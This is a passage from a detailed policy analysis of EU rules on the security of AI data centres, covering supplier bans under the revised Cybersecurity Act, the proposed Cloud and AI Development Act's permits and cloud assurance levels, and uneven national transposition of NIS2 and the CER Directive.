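This discretion makes sense because equipment ages at different rates. Suppose an operator replaces its servers evenly over five years and its electrical equipment evenly over fifteen. In 36 months it would replace 60% of the servers anyway, but only 20% of the electrical equipment. A 36-month deadline for both would therefore force it to scrap 40% of the servers and 80% of the electrical equipment early. The drawback is that operators ordering equipment for a new campus in 2026 cannot know which rule will apply to it.

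### What could be a key asset in an AI data centre

The articles of Title IV name no data centre equipment at all. The following table applies the Commission's criteria to the likeliest candidates.

| Equipment | What a hostile supplier could do | Case for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Tamper with firmware, withhold updates | Strong: essential, and very few suppliers |
| Switches, network cards and optical links | Copy or divert traffic, stop a training run | Strong, above all for switches |
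| Management controllers | Take over or switch off a server | Strong: they have deep access to every machine |
| Power and cooling controls | Overheat or shut down halls | Strong for continuity, weaker for data |
| Batteries and inverters | Disconnect backup power, disable safety limits | Moderate: depends on remote access |

Accelerators are the most important item and the one the bans would affect least. American companies design nearly all the accelerators in European data centres. If the EU designated the United States, the Commission would have to consider whether alternatives exist before imposing a ban, and it would find hardly any. A duty to buy from several suppliers would face the same problem, because the main competitors are also American.

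Management controllers are small computers on a server's main board that let administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the server is off. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in one widely used type of controller software. An American company had written it, so a ban based on the supplier's nationality would not have helped. NIS2 already covers the measures that would have helped, which are separate management networks and prompt updates.

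The bans would affect ordinary equipment most. Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion battery cells and are among the largest makers of the optical links that connect AI clusters. The electronics that manage a battery cabinet run software that could be tampered with, although the cells themselves do not. The bill also covers larger components that contain ICT components, so a European-branded chiller with a Chinese controller could fall under a ban on that controller's manufacturer.

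A ban would also apply to only some of the companies in a building. The facility operator would have to replace banned cooling controls, and the cloud provider would have to replace banned switches. A model developer that runs its own servers in a rented hall could keep the same switches if it is not a type of company listed in NIS2. Its in-house training site would usually be exempt for the same reason. However, the bill refers to types of company and leaves size limits to later acts, so it could apply to operators that are too small for NIS2.

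### The objections

China told other WTO members on 4 June that the provisions were discriminatory and broke WTO rules, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) reports that a Chinese trade promotion body added in July that they conflicted with the EU's commitments on services and investment.

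The EU can rely on the security exceptions in the WTO agreements, but these have limits. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review whether a state's claim of an international emergency was justified, and in 2022 another panel rejected the United States' argument that security justified its steel tariffs. A ban on one company's switches in a few critical systems, backed by a published risk assessment, would be easier to defend than the exclusion of a whole country's products from 18 sectors.

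Companies that would have to replace equipment object mainly to the cost. The European Commission estimates that the phase-out would cost mobile operators €3.4–4.3 billion a year over five years. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), the heads of 17 European telecoms companies warned that the phase-out could use up the money for new networks and disrupt services. A study by SEO Amsterdam Economics estimated first-year losses for Dutch businesses in all sectors at €290 million to €2.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026). A Netherlands–China business council paid for the study. The wide range mostly reflects how much depends on what the Commission decides to ban.

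The Commission replies that the whole package would save businesses up to €15.3 billion over five years, but those savings come from simpler compliance rules, and many would go to companies with no Chinese equipment to replace. BusinessEurope's *Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper* (2026) points out that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board wanted a better assessment of the benefits and avoided costs. The duty to study economic effects and alternative suppliers before each ban answers the objection better, provided the Commission is willing to drop a ban if the findings are unfavourable.

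Some governments are also reluctant to give the Commission so much power. Xinhua quotes a letter of 19 June in which the Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, expressed concern about designating whole countries and about unclear criteria and procedures. Such decisions also touch on national security, which the treaties leave to the Member States. The Commission replies that the bill does not prevent governments from acting on national security. Article 98 lets them adopt stricter supply chain rules, but it does not protect a government that wants to keep a supplier the EU has banned.

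The last objection is that the public evidence against particular companies is thin. Britain examined Huawei's products for years in a dedicated centre. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious and systematic defects, but the British authorities did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Supporters of restrictions answer that a product that is safe today may not stay safe, since the manufacturer can change it with an update and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. This argument justifies caution about equipment that needs constant updates and has access to sensitive data, but it is a poor reason to replace a component that has no network connection. The Commission's criteria for key assets would allow it to treat the two differently.

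### Parliament and Council in late 2026

National governments have already weakened the bill in the Council. They want the 36-month deadline for mobile networks to take account of the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*. Around the end of November, they decided to drop the designation of countries, which Kitson attributes to fear of Chinese economic retaliation. The EU would keep the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment, and would consider risks from foreign countries when it assesses each sector.

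Parliament could still insist on designation. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member speaking only for himself, has criticised the governments' retreat and argued that failing to name adversaries could reduce the EU's influence.

The change affects more than one article, because the supplier lists, the bans on key assets and the mobile phase-out all depend on the Commission's definition of a high-risk supplier as a company with ties to a designated country. Governments would need a new definition, presumably based on each company's conduct and ownership. This would be fairer to suppliers, which could respond to specific findings about themselves, but it would also be slower. Although Huawei is an obvious candidate for a list, an AI campus contains parts from hundreds of lesser-known manufacturers, and the Commission has asked for only 50 extra posts to cover the supply chain rules and several other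 tasks.

Even a quick agreement would not affect data centres soon. If the law entered into force in January 2028 and governments requested an assessment at once, the experts would have until July to complete it. If the Commission then took six months to adopt a ban and allowed three years for the phase-out, operators would have to comply by January 2032. By then they will have replaced most of the servers installed in 2026, but the batteries, inverters and cooling controls installed that year may still be in use.

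## The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, covers where companies can build data centres quickly and which cloud services public bodies may buy. To sell to a defence ministry, a cloud provider would have to show auditors its shareholders, staff records and source code. Companies applying for a faster data centre permit would not have to explain how they would protect the site.

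### Acceleration zones and the 12-month permit

The European Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Under Article 10, every Member State where companies are adding capacity must designate at least one "acceleration zone", an area where the authorities complete much of the permit work before any company applies. The deadline is six months after the law enters into force, but under Article 48 the law does not apply until a year after it enters into force, so one of the two dates will probably have to change.

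When a government chooses a zone, it must consider the size of the site, power grid and telecoms capacity, the phasing out of old copper lines, the reuse of waste heat, and ways to speed up permits. It should also prefer land that has already been built on, and check that the zone can operate sustainably and withstand a changing climate. The climate check comes closest to physical protection, since it should keep a zone off a flood plain, but nothing on the list concerns sabotage, intruders or cyberattacks. The government must involve all "relevant" authorities, which could include the police, but the only bodies that Article 10 names are telecoms and grid operators.

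The state then carries out the environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone and issues an "aggregated baseline permit" under Article 13. A company that builds there needs further permits only for what the baseline doesn't cover, such as features specific to its installation. The authorities must decide within 12 months of a "comprehensive" application, but Article 13 does not specify what happens if they miss the deadline. A single information point helps the company with everything from building permits to water use. The grid connection remains separate.

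Suppose a company wants to build a 200-megawatt campus on the site of an old coal plant. The government has already studied the effects on groundwater and traffic. The company submits its building plans and the details of its cooling and generators on 1 March 2029, and should have an answer by 1 March 2030. Unless national law requires it, nobody in this procedure has to check how close the server halls are to a public road or who can reach the substation.

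### Strategic projects

Under Article 14, the Commission could also designate individual data centres as "strategic projects", which would make them candidates for EU funding and national support. A project must meet at least two of five criteria:

| Criterion | Connection with the site's own security |
|---|---|
| Supports essential public functions, such as healthcare or public safety | None: it concerns what the site is used for |
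| Has highly sustainable or innovative features | Possible, if the innovation is a security technology |
| Contributes to the security and stability of the electricity grid | None: it concerns the grid |
| Uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU | Indirect, through less dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Relieves a major regional shortage of computing capacity | None |

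A campus with a weak fence and a poorly protected network could therefore qualify if it stored power for the grid and used some European processors. The designation lasts for the project's predicted lifetime. The Commission can withdraw it if the project stops meeting the criteria or if the application contained incorrect information relevant to those criteria, but poor security is not a ground for withdrawal.

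Recital 37 nevertheless calls data centres "critical infrastructure for the Union" in support of faster construction. The phrase has no legal effect of its own and does not make any operator a critical entity under the CER Directive.

### Where the bill does address the security of a site

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) include a research programme of eight "grand challenges". The first covers the sustainability, performance and security of data centres. It aims to make them more resistant to physical and cyber threats, "including targeted attacks", and to use more chips and quantum technology from the EU. The programme sets numerical targets for energy efficiency and server use, but none for security. Operators would not have to adopt any security technology it produces.

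Recital 20 states that the Union should foster "highly secured" computing infrastructure for training, testing and running defence AI, but the articles neither require this nor provide a budget for it. A government that wanted such a site would still have to write its own requirements.

Article 35 sets firmer requirements for a planned "EuroCloud Federation", in which public bodies could lend each other spare computing capacity at cost. The lender must own the hardware, directly or through an entity it controls, and take appropriate measures to keep the service secure and resilient. According to the recitals, these measures should include risk analysis, access control, incident handling and continuity planning. The lender must show the Commission that it meets these requirements before it shares any capacity, and the Commission can set more detailed rules by implementing act.

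A regional government that lends a few racks to its neighbour would therefore need the Commission to approve its security, while a private data centre campus a thousand times larger could open without such approval. The difference is partly reasonable, because the neighbour relies on the Commission's check and the private campus normally has to follow NIS2. But NIS2 doesn't require a site to get its supervisor's approval before it opens.

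### Fast permits and the reliance on NIS2

The European Commission appears to have left security out of the permit rules because it considers that NIS2 already covers it. This is mostly sensible for a single building. Planning offices normally deal with matters such as noise and drainage, and are poorly equipped to assess a door-entry system. A permit would also reflect the threats at the time it was issued, whereas NIS2 requires operators to review their risks every year. A second set of rules would add costs and might not improve protection. National fire and building codes would still apply under the 12-month limit.

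Some protection is cheap only at the design stage. After the Strasbourg fire, OVHcloud had to add power switches and extinguishers to existing sites, though including them in the original designs would have cost little. An established operator would have to include a planned site in its NIS2 risk assessment, but its supervisor might not look at the building until it was finished.

The zones also create a risk that no single operator can manage. If five companies each build a 100-megawatt campus in one zone, a single fire on a shared cable route could cut off 500 megawatts, much as arson on one bridge blacked out part of Berlin in January 2026. Article 10 requires governments, where appropriate, to analyse a zone's energy needs at least every three years, but not to count the separate routes that supply its power. The companies cannot easily fix a lack of separate routes afterwards, because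 they don't own the cables or choose where the zone lies.

CADA would also speed up permits for some sites that NIS2 does not cover. Its definition of a data centre, taken from EU energy statistics, does not require the site to have outside customers. A model developer could therefore build a site for training its own models in an acceleration zone and receive the full benefit of the baseline permit, even if the site fell outside NIS2 and held weights worth more than anything else in the zone.

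Relying on NIS2 is therefore reasonable for security inside an ordinary commercial data centre, but it leaves a gap for the layout of zones and for in-house training sites. Closing this gap need not delay projects. The authorities responsible for NIS2 and the CER Directive could assess each zone while the government studies the zone's energy needs, and give companies the results before they design their buildings. The legislators could also make the fast permit conditional on the operator accepting NIS2 duties. For strategic projects, which may receive public money, they could require a site security plan like the one in the gigafactory tender.

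### The four Union assurance levels

The second half of CADA grades cloud services by how well they withstand foreign pressure. Annex II sets out four "Union assurance levels", and a service at a higher level must also meet all the criteria of the lower ones.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | Provider in the EU | Provider and subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
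| Location | Infrastructure and data in the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | Infrastructure and technical support in the EU; customer data too, unless the buyer requires otherwise; data generated by using the service may never leave | As level 2 | As level 2, but sensitive customer data may never leave either |
| Staff | No rule on nationality | Based in the EU; screening and EU citizenship if the buyer requires them | EU citizens, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
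| Cybersecurity | "State-of-the-art" standards | Certificate at "substantial" level | Certificate at "substantial" level | Certificate at "high" level |
| Foreign control | Allowed, unless the country makes companies report software flaws too early | Allowed, with safeguards against access, disruption and foreign sanctions | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Barred |
| Software supply chain | No detailed rule | List of components, blocked remote functions, source code audits, migration plan | As level 2 | Also no foreign control over how the software develops |
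| Check | Self-assessment | Independent audit, reviewed every year | As level 2 | As level 2 |

The rule on software flaws at level 1 resembles the first test for designating a country under CSA2 and would probably exclude Chinese-controlled providers. American providers could reach level 1 through their European subsidiaries.

Level 2 is harder for providers with a foreign parent, because they must show that the parent cannot obtain customers' data or degrade the service. Annex III, which lists the evidence that auditors should request, describes a provider that is unable "legally, technically and operationally" to comply with a foreign demand. A subsidiary whose parent can replace its managers will struggle to prove that it is legally unable to comply. Encryption keys held by the customer do not protect data while an AI model is processing it, so proving technical inability may depend on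 confidential computing.

The Commission doubts that existing "sovereign" versions of foreign clouds solve the problem because, according to recital 48, they leave the service open to foreign laws and possible disruption. Yet level 2 would accept a foreign-controlled service with sufficient safeguards, so whether these versions qualify would depend largely on how strictly auditors read the word "unable".

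At level 3, Article 18 would let the Commission approve foreign countries whose companies can take part. The country must have an EU decision recognising its data protection, keep its market open to European cloud providers and give them equivalent access to public contracts. It must also have no power to make a provider cut off a service, apply most foreign sanctions or withhold advanced technology. American sanctions and export controls make approval of the United States unlikely. The Commission presented its plans to Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom while preparing the bill, but their sanctions laws could also make approval difficult.

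### Sovereignty without equal security

The levels rank independence from foreign states, not resistance to attack. Levels 2 and 3 require the same cybersecurity certificate, at the "substantial" level, which is designed to resist attackers with limited skills and resources. But under recital 62, level 3 services should be able to host EU classified information, which a foreign intelligence service would try hard to obtain. Separate rules on classified information would still apply and should require more than this certificate. A public buyer who looked only at the level number could easily assume that level 3 meant stronger physical and cyber security than level 2.

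It is also uncertain which certificates will count. Until the EU adopts EUCS, national schemes apply where they exist. In France that would presumably mean SecNumCloud. Germany's C5 produces an auditor's report rather than a certificate, so it is unclear whether it would count. A provider in a country without a scheme would have to show that it follows the highest standards under EU law. For several years, providers at the same Union assurance level could therefore undergo quite different technical checks.

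The proposal addresses physical protection almost entirely through these certificates. Annex III defines "infrastructure" to include the data centre, its cooling and the computers that manage the building, but the criterion requires only that these be located in the EU. Auditors would ask for exact street addresses, leases and entry logs to confirm the location, but would not have to assess perimeter security.

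This evidence would be valuable to an attacker because it includes the addresses of backup and disaster recovery sites. The provider's national authority must send it to the authorities of all other Member States during the recognition procedure. Article 20 binds auditors to confidentiality, but Article 17 contains no specific rule for the authorities, which would have to rely on their general duties of secrecy. For services that host defence work, it would be safer to let foreign reviewers inspect the sensitive documents without receiving copies.

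### Hardware, drivers and landlords

Annex II excludes hardware from its scope. The servers must be located in the EU, but a level 4 service could run on accelerators, network switches and cooling controls from any country. CSA2 is meant to deal with high-risk suppliers of such equipment. Under CADA, using European hardware can help a data centre qualify as a strategic project. It would also count towards the points that public bodies would have to award for "Union added value" when buying innovative cloud services or AI systems. A recital suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for this criterion.

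The exclusion covers accelerator chips but not the drivers and firmware they need, because these are software. At level 4, no company outside the EU may have effective control over the design, maintenance or future development of the software components. American companies write the drivers for nearly all the accelerators in European data centres. On a literal reading, almost no AI service could reach level 4 today.

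Firmware appears to count as software, because Annex II takes its definitions from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, under which anything that consists of computer code is software. Annex III also calls for evidence on firmware updates. An auditor might still treat firmware as part of the chip. Parliament and the Council would have to settle this explicitly, since the answer determines whether a defence ministry can run a modern AI model in a level 4 cloud.

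Level 3 is less strict. According to a note in Annex III, joint ventures between European and foreign companies can qualify, apparently at level 3. A service such as Thales's S3NS could probably reach level 3 if its staff met the citizenship rule. It would probably fail level 4 because Google decides how the underlying software develops.

At levels 3 and 4, the proposal bars foreign control of the provider and of subcontractors "involved in the provision" of the service, but at these levels that phrase covers only subcontractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information. An American-owned colocation company could therefore own the building and supply the power for a level 4 cloud, provided that its technicians had no such access.

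That is defensible for confidentiality, since a locked rack protects data from the landlord, but less so for continuity, because the landlord can switch off the cooling without access to the data. The level 2 criteria also apply at the higher levels. If a foreign-controlled landlord counted as a subcontractor, these criteria would require it to show that its owner could not disrupt the service, including through control of the building's power and cooling systems.

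The citizenship rule could also cover more people than expected, because Annex III suggests that "personnel" could include anyone with physical access to the equipment. A British or Turkish cooling engineer might then be unable to work in a level 3 hall, even under escort, unless the operator could show that the rule did not cover such engineers.

### Models and their weights

Recital 10 of CADA treats remote, on-demand access to an AI system as a cloud computing service and states that the definition is the same as in NIS2. It is uncertain whether a developer that sells access to a chatbot counts as a cloud provider under NIS2. A supervisor could cite the recital to argue that it does, although a recital in another law could not settle the question.

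The same recital excludes the AI system and its underlying model from the definition. The assurance levels would apply to how a provider delivers a model, but apparently not to who trained it. A ministry could use an American or Chinese model through a level 4 service if the model's weights were available to download. This gives public buyers more models to choose from, but any hidden behaviour planted during training would remain in the weights, and rules on ownership or location would not help detect it.

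From level 2 upwards, providers may not let foreign companies train AI systems on the data that a customer's use of the service generates, and they may never transfer that data outside the EU. If a ministry fine-tunes a model, the new weights would probably fall under both rules, because the ministry's use of the service produced them. The criteria include none of the specific measures against theft in the AI Act's Code of Practice, such as limits on outgoing traffic.

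### One provider applies for recognition

Suppose the European-owned provider with data centres near Paris and Frankfurt has its head office in Paris and wants level 3 recognition. For level 1, it would only have needed to assess itself and publish a statement. The French authority would still have checked the statement, unless the provider was a small or medium-sized company, in which case recognition would have been automatic throughout the EU.

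For level 3, the provider hires an auditor at its own expense. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have advised the provider on related matters in the previous year or carried out a CADA audit for it in the past ten years. The same auditor can return for the yearly reviews, but a new full audit would need a different firm. Few firms can audit both source code and shareholder agreements, so a small market might run short of eligible auditors.

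The auditor examines every shareholder with at least 5% of the capital or votes, up to the ultimate owners. It also looks for vetoes, rights to appoint directors, and loans or supply contracts that give an outsider similar influence. This review resembles the ownership check for gigafactories. The provider hands over a full list of its software components, shows that it has tested a switch to alternative software, and proves that administrators can connect only from inside the EU. If the opinion is negative, the auditor must recommend specific improvements and a timetable.

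Once the provider has a positive opinion, it applies to the French authority, which accepts the application on 1 February 2029. The authority has 60 days, until 2 April, to assess the evidence. If something is missing, it can pause this period, normally for no more than 30 days in total. It then sends a draft decision to the other Member States, which have another 60 days, until 1 June, to object. If none objects, the service is recognised across the EU and appears in a public register.

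Suppose, however, that the German authority objects because an American-owned company runs the Frankfurt building and its technicians may need access to sensitive information. The French authority then has until 16 June to keep or withdraw its draft. If it keeps the draft, Germany can refer the case to the Commission, whose decision binds both. The bill sets no deadline for that decision.

This last step could revive the dispute that stalled EUCS. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority might handle their applications for level 2. France could object to each one, and the Commission would have to decide case by case whether the safeguards against American law were good enough. This would be better than a deadlock over the rules, because each case would end in a decision that the losing side could challenge in court. But the Commission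 plans only 25 full-time posts for all of CADA, and existing staff would fill 15 of them.

After recognition, the provider must report any relevant change as soon as possible, for example if an American fund buys a large stake. Another country's authority can ask the French authority to investigate, and the French authority must normally answer within two months. It can inspect premises and impose fines, but Member States set the amounts, and the bill contains no minimum or maximum. Customers can claim compensation for losses caused by the provider's breaches.

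### Which level a public buyer needs

Article 29 would require Member States and EU institutions to assess risks within a year of the law's entry into force and at least every two years after that. They would identify the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve "public order". For each activity, they would choose level 2, 3 or 4 based on how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign state read it or interrupted the service. Under Article 30, buyers responsible for these activities could procure only services recognised at levels 2 to 4. All other public bodies would need services recognised at level 1 or above.

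A town library's booking system would probably need level 1. A government might choose level 2 for a public hospital's patient records and level 4 for software that plans military logistics. Another government could choose level 3 for the same kind of patient records. The European Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels.

The Commission would have some power to correct such differences. It would set the method for the assessments by implementing act, and governments would have to explain where they depart from it. If the Commission considered a chosen level inadequate, it could specify another. But the assessments cover defence and national security, which the treaties leave to the Member States. A government that had placed a military system at level 3 could argue that the Commission has no power to move it to level 4. The recitals also leave it to Member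 States to decide how sensitive their information is.

If an assessment shows that a public body needs a different service, it must switch within 12 months. That may be manageable for email, but moving a large AI system requires finding a provider with the right recognition and enough free accelerators, then testing whether the model and the software around it still work properly.

In exceptional and justified cases, buyers can avoid the rules if no suitable recognised service exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. These exceptions are necessary, because a hospital can't switch off its systems while it waits for a suitable service. But if no AI service reaches level 4, the top level, a defence ministry can use the first exception to buy a service with no recognition. The text does not require it to choose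 the highest level available, and adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

The first months could be difficult as well. If the law entered into force on 1 January 2028, it would apply from 1 January 2029, and governments could wait until that day to appoint their authorities. If a large provider applied that day and the authority accepted its application immediately, the provider would normally be recognised around 1 May. Until then, public bodies could choose among small providers at level 1 or rely on the exceptions.

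### Extension to private companies

Private companies in the most critical NIS2 sectors, such as energy, banking and health, could carry out similar assessments voluntarily under Article 31. After consulting the Member States, the Commission could also use a delegated act to make these assessments compulsory in specific circumstances and to set the measures that companies must take to reduce their risks. Parliament or the Council could block such an act.

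With this power, the Commission might require electricity companies to use level 3 clouds for controlling the grid, which would extend a rule for public buyers to a large private market. Data centre and cloud companies also belong to these sectors, so a facility operator that runs its cooling controls on a foreign cloud could have to move them, even if none of its tenants worked for the government.

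The European Commission also expects private companies in regulated sectors to copy public requirements voluntarily. A bank may find it easier to ask for "level 2" than to write its own terms on foreign law. The label would then influence buyers across the market well before any delegated act, including those who mistake it for a measure of technical security.

### The arguments for and against

The European Commission argues that Member States are already developing their own definitions of a sovereign cloud, and that these divide the market without solving a cross-border problem. A single set of levels would let a provider qualify once and sell to public bodies in every Member State. The Commission considers four levels more proportionate than a single strict rule, because buyers would have to exclude foreign-controlled services only where the risk justifies it.

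According to European Parliament Research, several EU stakeholders support the bill, while its critics are mostly from outside the EU and worry about access to the European market. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, called the bill discriminatory on the day the Commission presented it, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026).

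The bill's text partly supports both charges in that title. Levels 3 and 4 exclude companies because of who controls them, even if their technical security is excellent. And 27 governments could assign different levels to the same activity, so a provider might need level 2 in one country and level 3 in another. But the charge of fragmentation is weaker because a provider may already need separate national audits, and one country's scheme already limits foreign ownership.

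The EU would defend the exclusions by citing the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement, which allows measures necessary to protect public order. Recital 64 relies on this exception, which probably explains why the bill ties the higher levels to "public order" rather than to a general preference for European suppliers.

Some European critics think this threshold makes the bill too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso of Open Future and Kristina Irion argue that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open and interoperable European alternative. In their view, the Commission presents dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but treats it as an information security risk. They also criticise the public order threshold for the activities it leaves out.

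Their objection is strongest at level 1. If a government decides that an activity does not affect public order, the public body can keep buying from an American provider's European subsidiary that has assessed itself. Each purchase may be harmless, but together they maintain the dependence that the Commission wants to reduce. Governments will easily miss this combined effect if they assess the risks of one activity at a time.

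CCIA and Open Future can both be partly right, because the bill treats foreign companies very differently at its highest levels but perhaps changes little for most public spending. Extending the higher levels to more activities would address Warso and Irion's criticism, but it would make the public order defence harder to sustain before a trade tribunal, because a government can invoke public order much more plausibly for border control than for a library.

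### Parliament and Council in late 2026

By early December neither Parliament nor the Council had settled its position on CADA. Members of Parliament working on the bill want it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

Parliament's two lead negotiators have proposed amendments. Cattan (2026) welcomes them in an opinion article, *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, and reports that they would make the risk assessments more consistent, strengthen the audits and close several loopholes. The negotiators also seek greater consistency between the public and private sectors. If that meant higher assurance levels for private companies, it would affect most cloud providers more than any detail of the public procurement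 rules.

On data centres, the negotiators want public participation before a government designates a zone, benefits for local communities and more transparency about environmental effects. National strategies would have to take account of verified grid capacity and local water supplies. These changes respond to real public concerns, and checking grid capacity would also make power failures less likely. But none of the amendments that Cattan describes would add protection against intruders or sabotage to the criteria for zones or strategic projects. Greater transparency would need some care, so that telling residents how much water a campus will use does not also reveal where its cables enter the building.

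In the Council, the Irish presidency has drafted two sets of amendments that were not yet public when Cattan wrote. National governments would have to designate the zones, carry out the risk assessments and pay for any move to another cloud, so they have strong reasons to seek longer deadlines and wider exceptions.

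## How far the rules are the same across Member States

Under the laws already in force, an AI data centre's security duties vary by Member State. The technical rules for data centre and cloud providers vary least, because the Implementing Regulation applies directly. But some Member States have been years late in passing the national laws needed to enforce those rules, and governments differ in what they add for sites they consider vital. Under CADA, the 27 governments could also choose different cloud grades for the same public task.

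### The record on transposition

When a Member State misses the deadline for a directive, the Commission sends a letter of formal notice and then a "reasoned opinion", which is a final warning. After that, the Commission can take the state to the Court of Justice, which can impose a lump sum and daily penalties.

| Step | NIS2 | CER Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 17 October 2024 | 17 October 2024 |
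| Letters of formal notice | 28 November 2024, to 23 states | November 2024 |
| Reasoned opinions | May 2025, to 19 states | July 2025 |
| Court referral | 8 July 2026: France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain | 29 April 2026: Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden |

Only four Member States met the deadline for transposing NIS2, according to Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay* (2026). The list in the European Commission's *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024) implies that they were Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that the four states in the July case were more than 20 months late. For the CER Directive, Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to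 CJEU* names the seven states referred to the Court, and Water News Europe's *Seven EU countries taken to Court for failing to protect critical entities* (2026) describes the earlier steps.

The Commission has taken eight Member States to court over at least one of the directives, including France, the Netherlands and Spain over both. This count is several months old, and some of the eight may have passed the required laws since. It also leaves out any state whose law is incomplete but which the Commission has not sued.

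The delays affect data centres disproportionately. The EU's four largest data centre markets are Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, and three of them are in countries that the Commission sued over NIS2. The Implementing Regulation applies in those countries, but it specifies duties that NIS2 creates, and supervisors get their powers from national law. The Court of Justice held in *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987) that a state cannot rely on a directive against a company before transposing it. Until one of these countries transposes NIS2, its supervisor therefore probably cannot fine a provider under NIS2 for breaching the duties in the Regulation.

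### Germany, France and Ireland

Germany's NIS2 law took effect on 6 December 2025, almost 14 months late, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity*. The following month, the Bundestag passed the country's critical infrastructure law, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz. France and Ireland still lacked complete NIS2 laws in July 2026, so parts of the table describe their planned rules.

| | Germany | France | Ireland |
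|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | NIS2 size test; for critical sites, 3.5 megawatts of contracted IT load | NIS2 size test planned; government selects vital operators | NIS2 size test planned |
| Extra physical duties | Few, because the KRITIS-Dachgesetz exempts data centres from most of its duties | Protection plans for designated vital sites | On-site or nearby power for new grid connections |
| Registration | With the BSI; critical sites also with the civil protection agency, BBK | With ANSSI under the planned law | With the NIS2 authority under the planned law |
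| Supervisor | BSI | ANSSI for cybersecurity; ministries for vital sites | ComReg, the communications regulator, under the government's plan |

German law lets a company disregard any activity that is negligible relative to its whole business. A film studio that rents out a few spare racks could therefore stay outside NIS2 in Germany, while a similar studio in another Member State might be in scope. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, wants a similar exception for the whole EU. This would suit companies with a trivial sideline, but a model developer that rents out spare computing capacity could also try to use it.

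Germany's 3.5-megawatt threshold covers nearly every AI campus. Operators above it must use attack detection systems and must prove every three years that they comply with the cybersecurity rules. The KRITIS-Dachgesetz adds few requirements for the building itself, because Germany has adopted the CER Directive's exemption for digital infrastructure.

France has stricter physical rules for the sites it considers vital, and they are older than either directive. Since 2006 the government has designated "operators of vital importance", whose names it keeps secret. The operator writes a protection plan for each vital site, and the prefect, who represents the state locally, writes a matching plan for the police and emergency services. The two plans give both sides a reason to agree in advance how quickly the police would arrive. But only designated operators get this benefit, and a large AI campus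 does not automatically qualify.

Ireland was still working on a bill when the Commission sued it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). Its existing law, based on the first NIS directive, covers cloud providers but not companies that only rent out data halls. The most demanding Irish rule for a new site comes from the energy regulator, which decided in December 2025 that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match the demand they place on the grid. The regulator wanted to protect the country's electricity supply, but the rule could also keep a campus running through a long blackout if the operator designs this equipment to work without the grid.

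National rules on buildings and vital sites apply where the site is located, but NIS2 supervision of data centre and cloud providers depends on where each company has its main establishment. Two companies in the same building can therefore have different supervisors, both in other Member States.

### One campus under three countries' laws

Suppose a company builds a 100-megawatt campus near Frankfurt. It makes its cybersecurity decisions in Amsterdam and has no German subsidiary. It leases all the halls to a Californian model developer, which installs its own servers, trains a model on them and sells access to the model across the EU. The developer makes its cybersecurity decisions in California, where its security team works, and has most of its European staff in Dublin. Assume that the developer counts as a cloud provider under NIS2 and has signed the AI Act's Code of Practice.

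| Authority | Company that answers to it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure and national incident response team | Operator | NIS2 |
| Irish NIS2 supervisor and national incident response team | Developer | NIS2 |
| BSI and BBK in Germany | Operator | Registration of a critical site; any extra German duties |
| Local building, fire, environmental and workplace safety authorities | Mainly the operator | Construction, batteries, fuel and generators |
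| AI Office in Brussels | Developer | Protection of the model and its infrastructure |
| Dutch and Irish data protection authorities | Operator and developer respectively | Personal data, such as entry logs and users' chats |
| European financial supervisors | Operator, if they designate it | Services to banks and insurers |

Germany is the only one of the three countries whose NIS2 law was in force in July 2026, but under NIS2 it has jurisdiction over neither company. The Dutch authority supervises the operator and the Irish authority supervises the developer, and both would need German help to inspect the halls. Germany could treat the campus as critical because of its size, but it is doubtful whether it could impose its extra cybersecurity duties on the operator, which NIS2 places under Dutch jurisdiction.

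The operator could change this by setting up a German subsidiary to run the campus and make its own security decisions. The BSI would then supervise the subsidiary, even though the fence, guards and machines would be the same.

Several duties arise twice, either because both companies have them or because one company has them under two laws:

| Duty | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Dutch NIS2 register; German register of critical sites | Irish NIS2 register; notification of its model to the Commission |
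| Risk assessment | NIS2 | NIS2; Code of Practice |
| Control of entry | NIS2 | NIS2; Code of Practice |
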